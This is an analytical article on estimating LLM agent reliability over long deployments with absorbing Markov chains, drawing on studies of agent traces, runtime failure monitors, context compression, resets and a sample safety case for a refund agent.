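When attempts at a task share its difficulty, the formulas that assume independent attempts give too low a value for passᵏ and too high a value for pass@*k*. For example, the hypothetical refund agent succeeds on 72 percent of first attempts, so if its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five tries 99.8 percent of the time. If it always solves 72 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, it succeeds at least once in five tries on only 72 percent of them.

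According to the paper, attempts may also be dependent because they start from the same partial run, or because the team set the model to choose its most likely output every time, which can make five attempts nearly identical. A single chain fitted to pooled runs cannot correct for any of these causes because it has only one value of *R*.

### What the simulations tested

The paper first checked whether its two tests accept and reject the right chains. In 30 sets of 300 runs, all simulated from a first-order chain with five states, the software accepted the chain every time. In 15 sets simulated from a second-order chain, the success-time test rejected none and AIC rejected all 15. The success-time test uses only the lengths of successful runs, and a process with memory can produce much the same lengths as one without.

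The success-time test produced no rejections in 15 sets, but its chance of detecting this kind of memory could still be as high as about 18 percent. The simulated memory was strong, which made it easy to detect with AIC. The two chains differed by at least 1,310 AIC points in every set, compared with 11 in the refund agent's count table.

Weaker memory of earlier states would be harder to detect with this many states. A first-order chain with five working states and two endings has 30 free probabilities, and a full second-order chain has 150. The 120 extra probabilities add a penalty of 240, so the second-order chain has a lower AIC only if its improvement in fit is larger than that. The refund agent's improvement of 15.2 exceeded a penalty of 4, but would be far too small here.

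The main validation used chains that imitate seven agent frameworks, with states modelled on MAST, a public study of how multi-agent systems fail. For each framework, the researchers simulated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and compared its predictions with the other half. Over the first 50 steps, the predicted and observed shares of successful runs never differed by more than 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest gaps was 4.8 points. All seven chains passed the success-time test, with a lowest *p*-value of 0.78.

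Gaps of this size could come from the small test sets alone, since a success share near 50 percent, measured on 200 runs, has a standard error of 3.5 points. So the procedure did well, but on data generated by true absorbing chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that this result shows TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, not that real agents follow one. The MAST data lack the step-level details that the software needs.

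The simulation also made the states easy to identify. Each step was represented by a one-hot vector for its true state, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The noise would have to exceed eight standard deviations to push a step into the wrong group. States are far harder to identify in real logs, as the low agreement between annotators on activity types suggests.

None of the simulated agents changed during an episode. According to the paper, the success-time test should reveal such drift, but the paper contains no check of this. The test could easily miss a failure rate that rises late in an episode, because few runs succeed that late. The simulations also left out errors that become harder to repair over time and mixtures of easy and hard tasks, and only about 5 percent of the runs in the main validation were censored.

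Figures from different parts of the paper should not be combined, because the same names refer to different chains in different tables. One table lists each state's chances of success and failure for three frameworks, and another ranks frameworks by their chance of eventual success. The two can be compared because a chain's chance of eventual success is the average of success/(success + failure) over its states, weighted by how often runs end from each state.

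| Framework | States in the two tables | Eventual success implied by the state list | Eventual success in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 and 9 | 29–51% | 5.8% |
| Reflexion | 6 and 12 | 55–82% | 7.0% |
| Toolformer | 6 and 10 | 56–69% | 45.0% |

The main validation used another set of chains, with five states for each of these frameworks. The paper calls the ranking illustrative, so the ranking is not evidence that one framework is more reliable than another.

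### State machines from real runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* uses real data from twelve public datasets. Its method reduces each message in a run to a short label, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and treats the latest label as the state. The 2,000 coding runs from SWE-agent, a system that fixes reported software bugs, produce a diagram with 25 states. For tau2-bench, in which agents handle customer requests, the diagrams have 18 states for an airline, 19 for a shop and 43 for a telephone company.

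In held-out SWE-agent runs, 99.9 percent of steps followed a move already in the diagram. This score measures only whether a move had occurred before, not how often it occurs. The method also deletes most moves that appear only once in the data, which simplifies the diagram but could erase the only record of a rare fatal action.

Adding transition counts turns the diagram into a first-order chain of actions, and the study gives some evidence on whether real agents fit one. It measures uncertainty about the next action in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On held-out SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the latest action left 1.07 bits of uncertainty, while one that used the last seven left 0.69, so earlier actions carry a good deal of information that a first-order chain leaves out. Some of that information may not matter for reliability, since failure predictions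 got slightly worse when the features measuring how unusual a run is included one more past action.

The researchers also tried to predict which runs would fail, and scored each predictor by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5. On held-out runs, their predictor scored 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.94, 0.86 and 0.78 for tau2-bench's telecom, airline and retail tasks.

Much of this accuracy comes from information that a Markov chain does not contain, because the predictor also uses the length of messages and the rate of error reports in each state. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, features of this kind scored 0.81, while a predictor that only compared a run's transitions with those of successful and failed runs scored 0.63. The runs also came from many tasks, so part of every score may reflect task difficulty, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found for other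 predictors.

Predicting failure early is harder. Halfway through a SWE-agent run, the score was 0.73. A simple alarm that fired about a third of the way through reached 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. That is slightly worse than an alarm that went off for every run, which would have scored 0.914 because 84 percent of the runs failed.

The study reports a "recovery rate" of 95.7 percent within two steps on SWE-agent, where recovery means leaving a state associated with failure. An agent can do that by moving on to another action without repairing anything, and most of these runs failed, so the rate is a poor estimate of *r*.

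### The same diagram with different probabilities

The tau2-bench runs came from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single diagram built from runs of all four models covered every step of each model's held-out runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* concludes that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the diagram more than the model does.

The score was perfect partly because the pooled diagram already included moves from every model. Building a diagram from one model and testing it on another is a fairer comparison, and these diagrams still covered 96 to 99 percent of steps on average. High coverage is unsurprising when the software fixes much of the sequence. For example, a tool's reply follows every tool call, whichever model made the call.

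A state diagram shows only which transitions are possible. Two agents can share the four-state diagram and the same *q*, *b* and *g*, but one may recover with probability 0.20 per step and the other with 0.02. The first fails on 10.7 percent of tasks and the second on 30 percent. In a deployment with no set end, their mean times to failure are 187 and 67 steps.

The study's results suggest that the models' probabilities differ. A failure predictor scored 0.88 on average when trained and tested on the same model, but 0.79 when tested on a different one. The worst pair scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* also found stable differences in behaviour between models across 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, even after allowing for the task and the software around the model. A team that changes its model may therefore be able to keep its states when it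 recounts the transitions.

### Chains that monitor an agent while it works

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to choose the states. Its software records variables at each tool call, such as the number of attempts so far and whether the tests passed. The tree splits these records with yes-or-no questions, chosen for how well the answers predict the agent's next tool, and each final group becomes a state. These states can still hide an error, because an agent that has opened the wrong order will often use the same next tool as one that has opened the right order.

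They then fit a *Markov decision process*, which assigns probabilities to what happens after each tool call but leaves the choice of tool open. The software uses this model to calculate the highest possible chance of success and the lowest possible chance of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures describe the best case, so a low value for failure offers little reassurance. The software also uses raw counts without smoothing, so the lowest chance of failure is zero if the logs contain no failures.

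There is little evidence for this method. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 ordinary runs of random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies. Their software detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but the balance check raised many false alarms. They attribute the false alarms to states that combine different behaviour, and they had not yet built the part of the system that would split those states.

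ProbGuard, which Haoyu Wang and three co-authors introduced in 2025, is closer to an absorbing chain. Experts define its states with conditions, such as "there is a fork in the microwave and the microwave is on." The system learns transition probabilities from past runs and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

*Automata from Agent Traces* tests both its own method and its own version of ProbGuard on the same data. That version uses the latest action as the state because nobody had written safety conditions for these tasks.

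| Runs | ProbGuard, rebuilt with actions as states | *Automata from Agent Traces* |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| tau2-bench, telephone company | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| tau2-bench, shop | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The test was not a fair one of ProbGuard as designed, because it left out the expert conditions that ProbGuard depends on. But it was generous in another way, because the team reported the best of 20 settings and reversed the ranking whenever that gave a higher score, so no result could fall below 0.5. The scores suggest that a chain built only from action names is a poor predictor of which runs will fail.

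These scores also measure only how well a model ranks runs by risk. If a chain predicted half the true risk for every run, such as 5 percent instead of 10, its score would not change, even though a survival forecast needs accurate probabilities.

*ATLAS* (2026) continues the work on better states by using a language model to group an agent's actions and observations by meaning before learning a Markov chain. Its example is automated penetration testing, which looks for ways to break into a computer system. But no study published by early October 2026 appears to have fitted an absorbing chain to real agent runs and then checked its forecasts on longer ones. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists a held-out test on real coding and customer-service runs as its main remaining step. Even that test would split one set of runs in two, so both halves would contain runs of similar length.

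## When short tests can support claims about long deployments

In 20-step tests of the example agent (*q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.20, *b* = 0.05), 91.4 percent of runs end without a final failure. For a deployment of 1,000 steps, the chain gives 0.4 percent, while a team that treats the deployment as fifty such tests in a row might calculate 0.914⁵⁰, or 1.1 percent.

The team's figure is too high because they count every surviving agent as clean at the start of each block, although about 11 percent are contaminated at step 20. The figure is right only if something returns the agent to the clean state every 20 steps.

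Both answers also assume that steps 21 to 1,000 follow the same rules as the first 20, which no 20-step test can confirm.

### What has to hold

A forecast beyond the tested length depends on five conditions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The tests visited every state that matters in deployment, and visited it often | The forecast for the missing states repeats whatever the modeller assumed about them |
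| The states capture the history that matters | Agents with the same label behave differently, and the mix of agents changes as the run goes on |
| The probabilities stay the same over the longer run | The forecast applies early rates to steps where they no longer hold |
| The tests and the deployment have the same mix of tasks | The average rates belong to a mix that the agent will not meet |
| The test episodes last until the hazard levels off | Nobody has checked the level on which most of a long forecast depends |

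An agent may reach even common states only a few times in short tests. A 20-step test of the example agent contains only 1.7 contaminated steps on average, so 100 tests provide about 170 such steps and nine failures for estimating *r* and *b*. Other situations, such as an expired login, may not occur at all.

The last condition matters because, without tests that long, the long-run hazard is only a calculation from *q*, *r* and *b* that no test has checked. Short tests can also overestimate recovery when some errors are much harder to repair than others. For the example agent, 20 steps are just long enough. If *r* and *b* were both a tenth as large, errors would last longer and the hazard would need about 125 steps to get equally close to its long-run value.

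### How small errors compound

If the estimated hazard is wrong by *δ* per step, the forecast of survival over *n* steps is wrong by a factor of about e^(*nδ*). An error of 0.00007 makes no visible difference in a short test, but over 10,000 steps it makes the forecast wrong by a factor of e^0.7, or about 2. An agent with a hazard of 0.0001 per step survives 10,000 steps 37 percent of the time, while one with a hazard of 0.00017 does so 18 percent of the time. A team would need a little over 200,000 steps of testing to have an 80 percent chance of telling the two agents apart.

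Sampling error compounds in the same way. The 200 refund rollouts, with their 21 failures, put the mean time to failure between about 125 and 290 steps. Those two values lead to very different forecasts for long runs:

| Steps | Survival if the mean is 125 | Survival if the mean is 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 95% |
| 200 | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

At 1,000 steps the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100, even though all five conditions hold.

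### A failure that no 20-step test can reveal

Suppose that at step 100 the agent's conversation becomes too long for the model to read, and the software replaces the older part with a summary, which is called context compression. The summary omits which refunds the agent has already paid, and from then on every surviving agent has an additional 1 percent chance per step of making a fatal mistake. As before, 59 percent of agents survive to step 100. But only 12 percent (0.34 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) survive to step 200, compared with the 34 percent the chain predicts.

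More 20-step tests would not help. A million of them would give almost perfect estimates of *q*, *r* and *b*, and the data would pass the tests for memory and for changing probabilities, but the forecast would still be 34 percent.

Some evidence suggests that shortening the conversation can do harm. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave language models a series of small operations, such as updates to account balances, with either the full conversation or a shortened one. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36 percent with the full conversation and by about 50 percent with the shortened one. Mittal shortened the conversation throughout the run, so the experiment doesn't measure a sudden jump at a late step.

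Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggested the opposite, since one model kept a running total for longer when it saw fewer of its past turns. Shortening a conversation can remove old mistakes as well as information the agent still needs. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task, so a team can't assume compression is harmless and has to test its own agent past the point where compression occurs.

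### Measured success on longer tasks

In another of Mittal's tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden trail, inspecting each node to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on trails of two and four steps, 87 percent of the time on eight steps and 13 percent of the time on sixteen. Squaring the eight-step rate would predict 75 percent for sixteen steps. Judging by the published rates, there were probably only about 15 attempts at each length, but chance alone does not easily explain the gap between 75 and 13 percent.

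Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rises. This decline could occur even with a constant *q*, since the agents rarely recovered and unrepaired errors would have built up. The tasks were artificial and most of the models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

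In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks in coding, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% |

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on coding but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on documents. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while coding tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

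Success rates on short tasks also did not reliably predict which model would do best on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9 percent, but came fourth on the longest, at 66.7 percent. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on the shortest tasks, but on the longest Llama succeeded 54.5 percent of the time and Qwen3 34.3 percent.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the formula *pⁿ* predicts. In one of their two worked examples, Qwen3 30B succeeds on 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, but the observed rate is 22 percent. However, if we apply the same rule to all ten models, eight do better than predicted, some only slightly. The results show that success on short tasks does not determine success on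 long ones, but they don't establish a general law for the decline.

### What a reset has to clear

A reset replaces the running agent with a fresh copy that starts a new conversation. If each reset leaves the agent clean, a long deployment becomes a series of short episodes like those in the test, and the team can multiply the episodes' survival rates to get the rate for the whole deployment. In the running example, the benefit of resets depends heavily on how often they happen.

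| Agent returned to clean | Survival at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.4% |
| Every 20 steps | 1.1% |
| Every 5 steps | 10% |
| Every 2 steps | 47% |

The chain predicts that an agent reset to clean after every step never fails, because its table gives direct moves from clean to failed a probability of zero. If that probability were really 0.0005, survival at 1,000 steps would be 61 percent. Frequent resets therefore make the forecast depend on a probability that the team may never have measured.

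Real resets usually clear less than this. A new conversation removes a wrong belief from the agent's memory but leaves a wrong price on the order form. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge, for each of their 95 failed runs, whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. It judged that this would have worked in 35 runs, and that in 56 the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. The researchers did not rerun the agents to check these judgements.

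A check should probably accompany each reset. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. A reviewer who reads that evidence before the next block begins could correct the error or stop the run.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent between them, although they did not test this. They estimate that this would raise success on the longest tasks to the rate for short ones, from 79.8 to 92.9 percent for DeepSeek V3. But a task with *n* segments succeeds only if every segment does. If the segments are independent and as hard as the short tasks, the success rate is 0.929ⁿ, or 86 percent for two segments, 80 percent for three and 74 percent for four.

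Splitting helps much more if someone checks each segment and repeats the ones that failed. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each segment succeeds 99.5 percent of the time and four in a row succeed 98 percent of the time.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues combined a reset at every step with such a check in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

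A fresh call to the model GPT-4.1 mini made each move. It saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and answered with the next move and the position that would result. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

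1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the required lead. Suppose one vote in 1,000 is wrong. With a single vote per move, the chance of finishing a million moves without an error is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to 35 percent and a lead of three to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also credits the near-zero error rate to the combination of single-step tasks and voting on each one.

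This system is stable by design because each agent starts without a memory. The position, the previous move and the strategy are the only history that can affect it, so move 900,000 is the same kind of task as move 9. Because the right move is known for every position, Meyerson and colleagues could test late positions without playing up to them. They estimated the error rate on about 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found that it hardly changed with the number of discs.

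Even so, the sample could not guarantee that the full run would succeed. Voting picks the wrong answer at any position where the model gives a wrong move more often than the right one. If 10,000 random positions contain no such positions, the full puzzle could still contain about 300, and one is enough to ruin the run. The votes were also not completely independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and with looser filtering of answers, the first two votes were both wrong at far more positions than would be expected from independent votes.

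The full run then finished without an error, which is much stronger evidence than the sample. But one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 5 percent.

The method also needs a task that someone has already divided into small steps, each of which the model usually answers correctly. A refund agent could vote on the amount to pay, but if the order page is misleading, all the votes may be for the same wrong amount.

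### Better tests for a long forecast

A smaller set of runs several times longer is the most useful addition to short tests. The team should keep these runs out of the data used to fit the chain and write down its forecast before seeing the results. For the example agent, the chain predicts that 34 percent of runs will survive 200 steps, or about ten out of 30. If compression at step 100 adds the extra hazard, only about four will survive. A team that rejects the chain when five or fewer survive has an 84 percent chance of detecting the extra hazard and a 3 percent chance of rejecting a correct chain. The 30 runs take about 3,700 steps in total, slightly fewer than the 200 refund rollouts.

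The results have to include all the long runs. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models reached their daily usage limits after the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15 percent.

Tests can also start in the middle of a run, with errors already planted. If the example agent starts contaminated, a 20-step test contains an average of 5.0 contaminated steps instead of 1.7, and it ends in failure 25 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. The same number of tests therefore gives about three times as much information about *b*. The planted errors should resemble the ones the agent makes itself.

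To test late steps, the team can save the agent's full state at step 95 of some long runs and start many 20-step tests from there. About 10 percent of these tests would fail without the compression problem, compared with about 23 percent with it. Around 60 tests would usually reveal the difference. The saved states should include unrepaired errors in the proportion in which they occur. In the puzzle experiment, the random sample used only positions in which every earlier move was correct, so it did not show how the model handles a position that is already wrong.

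The forecast should use a pessimistic value for anything still untested. Suppose the team observes 1,000 steps after compression and sees no failures of the new kind. The rate of these failures could still be as high as 0.3 percent per step, so the forecast for 200 steps becomes 25 to 34 percent. Testing sets no such limit on the failure rate beyond the length of the longest test. An extra hazard of 0.001 per step that begins at step 200 would more than halve survival at 1,000 steps.

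### Do long tests make the chain unnecessary?

A team that has to run long tests anyway could count how many agents survive them. If the deployment is no longer than those tests, this is a good reason not to fit a chain, because counting survivors needs fewer assumptions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* likewise treats the observed success curve as the standard that a fitted chain has to match. The team can also extrapolate without a chain. Once the hazard has levelled off, the team can divide the later failures by the later steps and use the result as a constant hazard, without labelling any states.

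One reply is that the chain lets the team combine its short tests with the long runs. If ten of 30 long runs survive 200 steps, those runs alone give a 95 percent interval of 17 to 53 percent for the survival rate. Adding the 21 failures from the short rollouts narrows the interval to about 23 to 45 percent, if the two datasets agree.

Unlike a count of survivors, the chain can also help the team estimate the effect of a change, such as a higher recovery rate or a reset every 50 steps, and see whether agents failed because they made many errors or because they repaired few of them. A team that plans no changes and has enough long runs may reasonably decide that labelling the states is not worth the work.

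For deployments much longer than any test, neither method is enough on its own. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists forecasting beyond the observed lengths as a benefit of a fitted chain, but its check stopped at 50 simulated steps. A constant hazard estimated from long runs has the same weakness, because it too holds only if nothing changes after the last tested step.

### A sample claim for a safety case

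A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to work in shifts of up to 100 steps. Between shifts, a person corrects any open errors and starts a fresh copy of the agent. The payment system blocks refunds above $50.

The evidence consists of the 200 labelled rollouts, which averaged 20 steps, and 30 longer runs that the team did not use for fitting. The chain predicted that about 18 of the 30 would survive to step 100 and about ten to step 200. In this invented example, 17 and nine did. The claim could read:

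> Version 3 of the refund agent makes an irreversible mistake in at most 60 percent of 100-step shifts that start without an unrepaired error. The best estimate is 40 percent.

The upper figure allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling error alone puts survival at 100 steps between about 45 and 71 percent. The rollouts also contained no direct move to failure in 3,571 clean steps, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.084 percent per clean step. Including that rate lowers the bottom of the range from 45 percent to about 42, which the team rounds down to 40.

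A failure rate of 60 percent would be unacceptable for unlimited payments. With the $50 limit, the expected loss from the first irreversible mistake is at most $30 per shift, which the shop may be willing to accept. The claim should state its limits just as clearly:

- It covers only the first irreversible mistake in a shift. The chain stops there, so the shop needs a separate estimate of any later losses.
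- It applies to the tested model, instructions and tools, and to the same mix of refunds as in the tests.
- It assumes ordinary customers, and does not cover people who try to deceive the agent or failures that hit many agents at once.
- It does not apply to shifts longer than 100 steps or to shifts that begin without the human review.
- The shop withdraws it if 28 or more of the first 50 shifts end in an irreversible mistake. At a true rate of 40 percent this would happen less than 2 percent of the time, and at 60 percent about three times in four.

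### A reviewer's checklist

1. What counts as a step, and do the tests and the claim use the same unit?
2. How often did the tests visit each state, and which situations in deployment did they never reach?
3. How many failures, as opposed to steps, lie behind the estimate of *b*?
4. Who checked the labels, and did they also check when each error began and ended?
5. Could the tests for memory and for changing probabilities have detected a change large enough to alter the claim?
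6. How long were the longest runs that the team kept out of the fitting data, and are all the runs it started in the results?
7. What will happen for the first time after the last tested step? Candidates include context compression, an expired login, a full disk and a change of prices.
8. If the argument relies on resets, what do they leave in place, and has anyone measured how many agents are clean afterwards?
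9. Do the tasks and users match those in deployment, and what is the forecast for the hardest group alone?
10. Which probabilities did the team assume, and does the claim survive their pessimistic values?
11. Do the published numbers follow from one another? Mittal, for example, projects 42 percent success at eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is 2 percent.
12. Which observation in deployment would make the operator withdraw the claim, and who is watching for it?
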